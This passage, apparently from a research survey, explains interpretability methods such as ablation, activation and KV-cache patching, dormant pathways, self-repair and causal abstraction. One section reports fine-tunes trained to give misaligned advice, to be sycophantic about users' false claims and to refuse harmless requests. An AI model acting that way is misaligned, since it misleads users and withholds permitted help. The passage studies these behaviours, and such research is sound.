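Removing the most recent completed block from every sub-layer changed accuracy from 0.540 to 0.545, with an average penalty of 0.08, but it changed 18 of the 200 answers (9%). The scoring involves no random sampling, so the ablation must have caused all of these changes. In the control, removing the same block changed one answer. The trained model's answers therefore depend on this block, but the changes for better and for worse nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure. Some of the 18 may have been close calls between two options, where a slight disturbance is enough to change the answer.

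The average effect may also be small because another source supplies the same information, as Javadov acknowledges. Whether the sources overlap in this way depends on what each one contains, and accounts of that differ. In Chen and colleagues' equations, each block is the sum of only its own layers' outputs. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) describes the sources as running totals of all earlier layers' outputs, although its pseudocode restarts the sum at each block.

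On three short prompts, the control's logits differed by only about 0.21 on average from those of the same model in its ordinary form. If the current state had contained only the last few layers' outputs, giving it 84% of the weight would have badly disrupted a model that relies on the whole stream, so the control's current state must be a running total. The trained model runs in the same software, so its current state is probably a running total too. It would then include whatever the most recent completed block contains, so a small effect from removing that block would be unsurprising.

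If the sources are running totals, the current state would still include the embedding after Javadov removed it as a separate source. The degradation of 6.38 would then come from a change in proportions rather than from the loss of the word's identity.

Overlap between sources makes the weights less informative, because moving weight between two nearly identical sources hardly changes the mixture. Jain and Wallace found something similar in attention over words, where very different weights could often give nearly the same prediction. Luo and colleagues trained a 28-layer model in which every layer was a separate block, and the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers. Uniform weights over 28 sources would each be 0.036, so the weights were still clearly uneven, although Luo and colleagues call them nearly uniform.

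Removing several sources together can reveal whether one substitutes for another. Javadov removed everything except the current state, and the damage was 7.41, hardly more than the 7.25 from removing the embedding alone. This doesn't rule out substitution, because removing the embedding already reduces the model to chance, so further removals can do little more damage. A better test would keep the embedding and the current state and remove all the completed blocks. If that did much more damage than the separate removals combined, the blocks would be substituting for one another.

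### Averages over layers and tokens

Javadov reports the cost of removal separately for early, middle and late layers, but the weights only as averages over all layers. The embedding's effect in the MLPs comes entirely from the first nine layers, where removing it costs 6.38. In the middle and late layers the cost is almost exactly zero. An average weight of 0.228 is compatible with many patterns across depth. For example, if the embedding had a weight of 0.60 in the first nine MLPs and 0.05 in the other 19, its average would be

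$$\frac{9 \times 0.60 + 19 \times 0.05}{28} \approx 0.227 .$$

These weights are invented, but they would produce nearly the reported average. If the real weights were like these, the embedding would have the largest weight in the layers where removing it does the most damage. Large weights would then mark the important pathway, and averaging over depth would have hidden this.

The weights and the ablation also cover different token positions. Javadov measured the weights at the final token of correctly answered questions, while the ablation applies throughout the prompt and its effect is measured on all 200 questions. Removing the embedding therefore also changes how the early MLPs process every name and word in the list. The router's weights at those earlier tokens may be very different from its weights at the last one.

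Some differences between depths follow from the definitions. Older blocks appear to matter only in late attention, where removing them worsens performance by 1.73. Their lack of an early effect is almost no evidence of what the model learned, because a sub-layer has older blocks to read only when it has at least four sources, which is true in only one of the first nine layers.

Averaging over tokens may lose less than averaging over layers. Chen and colleagues trained a version with one learned weight for each source at each layer, kept the same for every input. It reached a loss of 1.749, achieving 59% of the improvement that full routing makes over an ordinary stream. This version could learn a different weight for each source, whereas Taylor's test gave every direction the same weight. In that model, much of the benefit came from weights that don't depend on the text.

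### How much the retrieval task can support

The trained model answered 54% of the questions correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25%, but a model can do better than that without retrieving anything, simply by choosing a word that appears in the prompt. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), which tests retrieval in several architectures, reports both baselines, on the grounds that only beating the higher one counts as retrieval. Javadov's prompts contain two, three or four pairs with equal probability, so the higher baseline is

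$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.36 .$$

If the model either retrieves an answer or picks a listed word at random, it retrieves answers to only about 28% of the questions. The performance drops are therefore averages over many questions for which the model may have had no retrieval mechanism to damage.

A fall in the log-probability of the correct word is also not specific to retrieval. It can mean that the model confuses the names or that it no longer produces sensible text, and disrupting the input to the first nine MLPs could easily cause the second problem. Javadov reports accuracy only for removals from both kinds of sub-layer together, so the figure of 6.38 doesn't show which problem occurred. Measuring the same ablation's effect on ordinary prose would show how much of the damage is general.

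Javadov studied one trained model and reports no error bars. A second training run might result in different pathways. The results may also depend on how Attention Residuals are implemented. At about a billion parameters, Luo and colleagues' own implementation had 6.9% higher perplexity than an ordinary residual stream, whereas Chen and colleagues' version had a lower loss than the ordinary stream at every size they tested.

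A router's average weight on a source doesn't measure how much the model relies on that source. The embedding's results show this for Javadov's model, whether the reason is depth, position or vector size. Since a source's contribution is its weight times its vector, there is reason to expect the same in other models. Whether the weight at a particular layer and token is a better guide remains open. One could test this by recording each source's weight and vector length at every read, then comparing their product with how much worse the model does when that source is replaced at the same layer and token.

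## What do interventions establish, and how can they mislead?

An ablation always replaces a component's output with something else, and the choice of replacement determines what the ablation tests. The simplest case is a component whose output on each prompt is a single number.

| Operation | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Does the behaviour survive if the component adds nothing? |
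| Mean ablation | The component's average over many texts | Does the behaviour need this output to vary with the text? |
| Resample ablation | Its value on an unrelated text | Does the behaviour need this output to carry information about the present text? |
| Patching, altered run into original run | Its value on a prompt that differs in one chosen respect | Does the behaviour rely on this component for that difference? |
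| Patching, original run into altered run | Its value on the original prompt | Is this value sufficient to bring the behaviour back? |

In a typical pair of prompts for patching, from *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), "The manager" calls for "is" and "The managers" calls for "are". Noising copies a component's value from the plural run into the singular run. If this makes the model prefer "are", the model's choice of verb relies on that value. Denoising copies the singular value into the plural run, and if this makes the model prefer "is", the value is sufficient for that choice.

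Mueller notes that researchers generally consider zero ablation unprincipled unless zero is the component's default value, as it is for a sparse autoencoder's features. Zero is also a natural value for a complete LoRA adapter, because removing it restores the base model exactly. Zeroing the adapter in only one layer is less natural, because the adapters in the other layers were trained alongside it.

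Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false one and record a neuron's activation on both. If $a(x)$ is the activation on the prompt under study and $a(x')$ the activation on its partner, an imposed value $v$ has the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

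A hypothetical neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement, 2 on its false partner, and 5 on average over many texts. On the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the activation at 6, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 changes the activation to 2, its value on the false partner.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
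|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | +2 |
| The average, 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |

Zero ablation, which is meant to remove the neuron's signal, doubles it on both the true and the false statement, and reverses it only on the true one. These errors cancel in the average over both statements only if the model's response is proportional to the size of the intervention, and they remain on any single prompt.

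### Two modules with the same job

Suppose two modules produce the numbers $A$ and $B$, both equal to 5, and removing a module sets its number to 0. The effect of removing the modules depends on how the model combines $A$ and $B$.

| Output | Both present | $A$ removed | $B$ removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(A, B)$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| $\min(A, B)$ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A + B$ | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

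Suppose modules A and B each output 5, and removing a module sets its output to 0. If the final output is $\max(A, B)$, removing either module alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one module at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both shows that the output depends on the pair. Denoising also shows this, since restoring either module to a run with both removed brings the output back to 5. But denoising one module at a time misses modules that only have an effect together. If the final output is $\min(A, B)$, restoring one alone leaves it at 0. Mueller therefore recommends both injecting a component's activation where it is absent and removing it where it is present.

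Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical. A set of 1,000 components contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. Small modules are again easier to test. A model with one cache gate in each of 32 layers has only 496 pairs of gates, so a researcher can test every pair.

### Exchanging caches between a model and its fine-tune

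A fine-tuned model that answers every question in German might process the question differently, or choose its words differently as it writes. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, October 2026) separated these possibilities by having one model process the prompt and another write the answer. The second model attends to the prompt's keys and values, which the first model computed. In an ordinary transformer, this cache of keys and values is the only route by which earlier positions influence later ones. Loos and Eberle exchanged whole caches, whereas Diaz's swap between Cartridges moved only the keys.

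They used three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) and trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter for each of 12 tasks. Four tasks taught conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step despite an instruction to give only the answer. Four taught dispositions: three taught emergent misalignment, from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and one taught sycophancy, here meaning endorsing a user's false claims. The last four taught capabilities: extracting records in a private format, parsing requests into labelled trees, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols (one task each).

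One model, the source, supplied the cache for every prompt token except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the answer. In the third case, the writing model chose each token of the answer, and the source computed that token's keys and values for the cache. For each combination, Loos and Eberle sampled 20 answers to each of 43 to 150 prompts.

When the base model used a fine-tuned model's cache, it adopted most of the conventions, although on Qwen2.5 only about 48% of its answers were in lower case. The dispositions also transferred to a large extent. Training on bad medical advice raised Qwen2.5's rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 7.2%, and the base model's rate was 4.8% when the fine-tuned model supplied the cache for both prompt and answer. The capabilities mostly didn't transfer, apart from some of the phonetic transcription. Fine-tuned models that used the base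 model's cache lost most of their conventions and dispositions but kept most of their capabilities.

Loos and Eberle sort the behaviours by whether the fine-tuned model's cache is sufficient for them and whether the fine-tuned model relies on it.

| | Relies on the cache | Does not rely on the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Cache sufficient | German, refusal, lower case, misalignment, sycophancy, and step-by-step reasoning on the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
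| Cache insufficient | Misalignment on Qwen, when the patch leaves out the last prompt token | Record extraction, parsing, both transcription tasks |

Llama's step-by-step reasoning resembles $\max(A, B)$, because either the cache or the fine-tuned weights used in writing are enough to produce it. This is weak evidence of redundancy, since Llama's base model already reasons step by step fairly often. The misalignment in the bottom row resembles $\min(A, B)$, because it needs both the cache and the weights.

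The scoring could exaggerate the split between capabilities and the rest. An extracted record counts only if every field is right, so a cache that carried half of the necessary information would score zero. Two other results make this explanation unlikely. The fine-tuned models still produced many exact matches from the base model's cache, so they don't need their own cache. When Loos and Eberle compared next-token probabilities instead of finished answers, the base model mostly stayed close to its ordinary behaviour on these tasks, even with the fine-tuned model's cache.

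They used the same comparison to find which positions matter, extending the patched part of the cache one token at a time. If $D_B$ and $D_F$ measure how far the resulting predictions are from those of the base and the fine-tuned model, the score is

$$s = \frac{D_B}{D_B + D_F},$$

which is 0 for the base model and 1 for the fine-tuned one. Most of the movement came at a few positions in the system prompt and the chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's turn ends and the answer begins. The user's own words mostly made little difference. On Qwen3.5, the score for conventions and dispositions was still only 0.02 to 0.17 when the fine-tuned model supplied everything up to the end of the user's text, so nearly all of the shift came from the template tokens after it. The score measures relative distance, however. Distances of 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.75, and so do distances of 3 and 1,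 where the predictions resemble neither model's.

The pivotal tokens are identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning writes the behaviour into positions it always encounters, where it works like a steering signal for something the base model can already do. Nadaf's experiments on emergent misalignment also support this idea. Loos and Eberle describe a study by Zhao and colleagues (2026) that tested it during training, in which keeping the keys and values at template positions close to the base model's reduced the unwanted generalisation.

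When the fine-tuned models parsed requests with the base model supplying the cache for both the prompt and the answer, 17% to 41% of completions fell into incoherent loops, such as repeating the same label. The models' scores also fell, but this doesn't show where their knowledge of parsing is stored, because a model that can no longer write coherently would fail at parsing in any case.

The categories also depend on the learning rate. At the standard rate of $10^{-5}$, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when it worked from the base model's cache. At $10^{-4}$ it still gave 64% of its answers in German, and at $2 \times 10^{-4}$ it gave 86%. At all three rates, the fine-tuned model's cache made the base model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time. A higher learning rate therefore moves German from the top left of the table to the top right. Full fine-tuning, which updates every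 parameter, followed the same curve at about an eighth of the learning rate. At its highest rates, the fine-tuned models answered in German at least 97% of the time, but their cache made the base model do so only 21% of the time. The result for capabilities was steadier, since even at $10^{-4}$ the fine-tuned model's cache gave the base model no correct records or parses.

### Moving an intermediate result

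Exchanging caches between two runs of the same model can test where it holds an intermediate result. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. Although the dots have no content, they raised the accuracy of the large model DeepSeek V3 from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Projecting the residual stream at the dots onto the vocabulary often revealed the retrieved number.

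To test whether the model uses what it stores at the dots, Brauer and colleagues ran it on two questions with different facts but the same number to add, then copied the keys and values at the dots from one run (the donor) into the other. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens. In systems of equations, where the model computes the intermediate number instead of recalling it, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15.

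The answer itself switched to the donor's much less often, in 13% of the fact questions and 6.4% of the equations. In the equations, the transplant changed the answer 34.7% of the time, so in about 28% of cases the model gave a different answer that wasn't the donor's. These results are good evidence that the contents of the filler positions affect the answer, but transplanting them was sufficient to produce the donor's answer in only a minority of cases. This is probably partly because the original question remains in the cache. The model attends to the question less when dots are present but can still read it, and it solves about half of the fact questions without any dots. Blocking attention from the answer position to the question during the transplant would show how much the filler alone can influence the answer.

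In a further experiment on sums of two atomic numbers with 50 dots, Brauer and colleagues found 12 of the 53 filler positions at which the first number was often decodable. They then transplanted positions between questions that differed only in that number. Transplanting all 53 positions raised the donor question's answer by 70 ranks, and transplanting the 12 raised it by 65, or 93% as much. The other 41 together raised it by only 12 ranks. The decodable positions therefore account for most of the effect. But a transplant moves everything stored at a position, so it doesn't establish that the model uses the direction in which the number is decodable. Sharma and colleagues' bracket models show that the direction in which something is decodable can differ from the one the model uses.

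### States that never occur

Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 never processed text with the base model's cache during training, so the loops might be its response to an unfamiliar mixture of states. An imposed state can be unfamiliar even when each part of it looks ordinary. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. If the circle has radius 5, typical pairs are (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−4, 3). If the points are spread evenly, replacing both activations with their means gives (0, 0), a pair the neurons never produce. Resampling both neurons together avoids this problem because it copies a pair that really occurred. Resampling only the first neuron can still give a pair off the circle, as when the 5 from (5, 0) replaces the 3 in (3, 4) to give (5, 4).

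Later layers may respond to such a state in ways they never would in an ordinary run. Javadov's renormalised ablations have this weakness too, since they can form a mixture that training never produced. Mueller accepts that these interventions are not fully principled but defends them as a practical way to establish that a behaviour depends on a component. That defence works better for showing that an effect exists than for measuring its size. If a model collapses after an ablation, the component's output mattered in some way, but the damage doesn't measure what the component contributes when the model runs normally.

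It helps to measure whether the model still works in general after an intervention. For the conventions and sycophancy, Loos and Eberle had a language model grade the patched answers for coherence. Average scores were between 97 and 99 out of 100, so general breakdown doesn't explain why those behaviours disappeared. It also helps to keep the intervention within the natural range. Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses they measured were nearly linear for doses between −1 and +1 but levelled off at stronger doses. An experiment that used only zero ablation on a neuron like the invented one, with doses of −2 and +2, would miss the linear range.

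### A patch through an unused direction

An intervention can change behaviour exactly as expected and still lead researchers to misidentify where the model stores a property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can have the expected effect by activating a *dormant parallel pathway*, which plays no part in ordinary runs.

An invented stream with three coordinates shows how. It is $(1, 0, 1)$ for a singular subject and $(-1, 0, -1)$ for a plural one. Later layers compute $y = 2h_2 + h_3$ and choose "is" if $y$ is positive and "are" if it is negative. The first coordinate tracks the subject's number, but nothing reads it. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero, so the third does all the work. A researcher now patches the direction $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from the plural run into the singular run:

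$$h' = h + \big[(h_{\text{plural}} - h) \cdot d\big]\, d = (1, 0, 1) - (1, 1, 0) = (0, -1, 1).$$

The output changes from $y = 1$ to $y = -2 + 1 = -1$, so the model outputs "are". The patch never changed the third coordinate, even though its effect makes it look as if it found where the model stores number. Patching along $d$ used the difference between the runs in the unread first coordinate to change the second coordinate, which affects the output.

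A search for effective directions can find such mixtures by itself. *Distributed alignment search*, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends, rotates a model's activations and trains the rotation to maximise interchange intervention accuracy. In the example, the direction $d$ scores as well as the true one. Patching the coordinates separately shows that $d$ is a mixture. Patching the first changes nothing because later layers don't use it, and patching the second changes nothing because it is zero in both runs.

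Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching, and they discuss what further evidence would support a patched subspace. Wu and colleagues argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

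The dispute is partly about a definition, but the invented stream suggests a practical criterion that doesn't depend on it, which is whether the patched state resembles natural ones. Patching along $d$ puts −1 in a coordinate that is otherwise always zero, so this comparison would have caught the problem. Patching along $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which also includes the unread coordinate, gives $(-1, 0, -1)$, exactly the state of a plural run. The comparison is much harder in a stream with thousands of coordinates.

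The usual control, patching a random subspace of the same size, doesn't help much. In a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a random direction has almost no overlap with any particular dormant one, so patching it will nearly always appear to have little effect. It is safer to choose directions without optimising for their effect. Nadaf took the persona subspace from differences between natural activations, and Ahmad and colleagues chose most of their directions from the weights before running any interventions.

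### When later layers compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported that after one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. An ablation can therefore understate what a component contributes in an ordinary run. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have led the network to develop backups. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the most systematic later study, by Rushing and Nanda (2024), concluded that this self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have one explanation.

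Ahmad and colleagues argue that the effect called "repair" has a single explanation and is misnamed. In their account, some later components counteract an earlier one even in ordinary runs, and an ablation merely removes what they were counteracting. Suppose a core neuron adds $5\lambda$ to the model's preference for the right answer, where $\lambda$ is the strength of its signal, and a later neuron adds $1 - 3\lambda$. In an ordinary run, with $\lambda = 1$, they add 5 and −2, for a total of 3. If a researcher removes the core neuron's signal, so that $\lambda = 0$, they add 0 and 1. The preference falls by only 2, although the core neuron was adding 5. This can look as if the later neuron changed its behavior to compensate for the ablation, but the same formula gives its contribution in both runs.

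A single deletion can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it gives only one point besides the ordinary run. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the dose. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they first identified one or two core neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect. At each dose they then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed, by replacing its activation with the value from the partner statement in the equally dosed model. They fitted lines to the contributions,

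$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is what direction $r$ contributes at a dose of 0. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ marks a counterweight, which opposes the core neurons' signal, and a positive slope marks a relay, which passes it on. They found a reliable slope for 68 of the 81 directions, 52 of them counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 in the ordinary run to +3.9 at strong doses.

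The lines also predicted contributions at two doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. As the researchers acknowledge, those doses lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might have predicted them too. A backup that came on gradually might therefore pass this test, though one that switched on suddenly would fit badly. The researchers also selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights is weak evidence about components in general. On a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes a sentence with the right name, seven of ten testable heads fit the law, and all seven were counterweights. These results are good evidence that much apparent repair is continuous opposition, but two tasks are a narrow basis for explaining all of it that way.

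Opposition between layers occurs in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both layers write vectors of the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of what the first wrote. The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining. Cosines are only correlations, but Patrawala and colleagues also report that when they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. This resembles a counterweight, but it acts between whole adjacent layers, whereas the Gemma neuron sits ten layers after one of the core neurons it opposes.

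Later layers do not always compensate for an ablation. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, found that performance often dropped right after an ablated layer and recovered in later ones, but in TabPFN(2.5) it typically did not recover after ablations of early layers.

How much compensation matters depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if she deletes an adapter needs the total effect, including any compensation, and ablation measures that. But ablation is a poor measure of what the adapter contributes while it is present. To estimate that contribution, a researcher can hold later components at their original values during the ablation, although this creates another state that the model would not produce.

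### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller traces the problem with redundant modules to the counterfactual definition of a cause that underlies interventions, in which a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. If two rocks hit a bottle at the same time and either rock alone would have broken it, neither counts as a cause, a case philosophers call overdetermination. In preemption, one rock arrives first, and the other would have broken the bottle only if the first had missed. Mueller classes the Hydra effect as preemption, since ablating the main component reveals the backup. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because nothing indicates which components to remove together.

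Interventions can miss redundant components even though networks are continuous and removing one such component should have a small effect. Mueller argues that this happens because researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold. Suppose two modules feed an output $\sigma(4A + 4B - 2)$, with $A$ and $B$ equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed. The output is 0.998 with both, 0.88 with one and 0.12 with neither. Removing either module alone lowers the output by only about 0.12, so a search with a threshold of 0.2 would discard both, although removing both lowers the output by 0.88.

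Simultaneous overdetermination occurs when several causes are present at once and each is enough to produce the effect. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in large language models, where several causes usually add up instead. The German fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 trained at high learning rates are a plausible example. The behaviour survives when the base model processes all of the prompt except the last token, or when it processes only the last token and everything after it, but disappears when the base model does both. These are large parts of the computation, so the example doesn't show how often single neurons or heads are redundant.

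Even when $A$ affects $B$ and $B$ affects the output, $A$ may not affect the output. For example, suppose $B = A$ and the output is $B - A$. Changing $B$ alone changes the output, but changing $A$ changes $B$ by the same amount, so the output stays at zero. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him. The boulder makes him duck and ducking saves his life, but the boulder does not save him.

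A method that keeps only components with an effect on the output can therefore leave out the steps that explain an important component. Mueller found an example in how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. An earlier study had traced the behaviour to a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but its graph showed nothing leading into that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. In the new graph, features for individual numbers led to features for lists of numbers, then to features for increasing sequences, and finally to the layer 3 feature. The graph also contained features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts in the sample more than how the model counts. Mueller recommends using more varied texts to filter out such features, because a graph that includes every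 local influence soon becomes too large to interpret.

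## Could a different explanation fit the same evidence?

More than one explanation can pass every ablation and patch that a researcher tries. Suppose the invented cache gate at layer 12 keeps a token only when the token is inside a code block ($a = 1$) and is part of a name ($b = 1$). At least three formulas compute this.

| $a, b$ | $\min(a, b)$ | $a \times b$ | $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
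| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Testing more inputs with values of 0 and 1 cannot distinguish the three formulas. Intermediate values can, but the researcher must choose them carefully because all three formulas agree whenever either input is 1. If values such as 0.5 never occur in real text, the choice of formula doesn't affect what the gate keeps, but it still matters to a claim about how the gate works.

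The other way to separate the formulas is to intervene on intermediate states. A network might find the minimum by comparison. It sets $c = 1$ if $a < b$ and $c = 0$ otherwise, then outputs $a$ if $c = 1$ and $b$ if $c = 0$. On the input (1, 0), $c$ is 0 and the output is $b = 0$. On (0, 1), $c$ is 1 and the output is $a = 0$. The researcher then copies $c$ from the run on (0, 1) into the run on (1, 0), which is called an interchange intervention. The network now has $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$, so it outputs 1, which neither original run produced. A network that multiplies does not use $c$ and still outputs 0. An output of 1 would be good evidence for the comparison, but an output of 0 is ambiguous, because the researcher may have copied the wrong part of the state.

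### What counts as the same computation?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general condition for an algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ to be a causal abstraction of a network $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}) .$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega$ translates it into an intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into values for the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone doesn't specify where the network represents each variable. A *constructive* abstraction adds that information by assigning each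 variable its own non-overlapping block of the network.

The condition doesn't specify which translations to allow, and that choice matters a great deal. Geiger and colleagues compare two circuits that take four bits. The first computes $B_1$, whether the first two bits match, and $B_2$, whether the last two match, then outputs whether $B_1$ equals $B_2$. The second computes $D_1$, which is the same as $B_1$, and $D_2$, which is already the final answer, then copies $D_2$ to the output. For the bits 1, 1, 0, 1, the first circuit has $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, the second has $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$, and both output 0. For 0, 1, 0, 1, the first has $B_1 = 0$ and $B_2 = 0$, the second has $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 1$, and both output 1.

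In every case $B_2$ is 1 exactly when $D_1$ equals $D_2$, so a reversible translation turns the second circuit into the first. If that translation is allowed, a circuit that already contains the answer also counts as implementing an algorithm that has not yet computed it.

Philosophers ran into this problem decades ago. As Geiger and colleagues recount, an early proposal was that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping from its states to computational states makes the transitions match. A series of "triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that such mappings are too easy to find. Interpretability has the same problem because several algorithms can fit one network. It also has to deal with the reverse problem, *multiple realisability*, in which different mechanisms carry out the same computation, such as networks with very different weights that implement the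 same algorithm.

### Eighty-five circuits for one function

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a unique explanation of a fixed behaviour. They took the term *identifiability* from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow it only one value. They used networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation, which nobody can do for a language model.

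One of the networks computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits (parts of the network) that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly. The neurons in these circuits could be interpreted as steps in a logical computation in 45,543 ways, an average of about 536 per circuit. A separate search started from candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

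The result depends on what counts as a fit and what counts as a different explanation. XOR has only four input combinations, so its behaviour does little to constrain an explanation. Some of the interpretations may differ only in naming. If a neuron is active when A is true and silent otherwise, activity can stand for "A" or silence can stand for "not A", and three such neurons allow $2^3 = 8$ combinations of labels for a single mechanism. The counts show that the criteria don't select a single explanation, but they don't measure how much the remaining explanations disagree.

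Méloux and colleagues discuss two ways to respond when several explanations fit the same evidence. Researchers can tighten the criteria until fewer explanations pass, or accept several as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or shows how to change it. Tightening the criteria is easier for a small module. For example, a researcher who suspects that two descriptions of a gate differ only in labels can compare their predictions for every value the gate could take.

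### A map that does the network's work

Most tests of causal abstraction in language models use an *alignment map* rather than looking for variables in single neurons. The map is a reversible function that rewrites a hidden state in new coordinates and assigns some of them to a variable of the algorithm. The experimenter swaps those coordinates between two runs and maps the result back into the network. Distributed alignment search, for example, trains a rotation as its alignment map.

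Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for interventions that copy values from real inputs. The result depends on five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must give different inputs different hidden states, and for each possible output, every layer must have a hidden state that leads to it. The algorithm's steps must fit the order of the network's layers, and the network must solve the task.

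These assumptions let the map do the computation itself. Because each hidden state comes from only one input, the map can recover that input and compute the value of the algorithm's variable. After the swap, it can return a hidden state that produces the output the algorithm predicts, since such a state always exists. The interchange test then succeeds even if the network contains nothing like the variable.

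The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different hidden states, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. But the theorem establishes only that a map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from a limited number of examples.

Their experiments suggest that such a map can often be learned. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, then has Kristi give something to somebody, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second name. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the two smallest never learned the task. Yet a non-linear map aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and even reached 100% interchange intervention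 accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored nearly perfectly throughout training.

The maps did not fit every algorithm. In a second task, small networks received two pairs of vectors and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did. An algorithm that first copies one of the four vectors stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, since the copied vector seems to be recoverable from the hidden states. The failure illustrates that training may not find a suitable map even if one exists.

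### Would a simpler map solve the problem?

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. With a linear map, alignment in the largest Pythia model rose with performance during training and came close to perfect only at the end, as it should if the test measures what the model has learned. But this restriction assumes that the network stores the variable along straight directions, and a linear map can miss a variable that the network uses but stores differently. In the vector-pair task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear maps did well in all three. A researcher can't tell from these scores whether the third layer stored the variable non-linearly or the more powerful map supplied it. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the unresolved debate over how powerful a probe should be. They also observe that even linear maps sometimes score above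 the model's own accuracy, so a linear map may be learning part of the task too.

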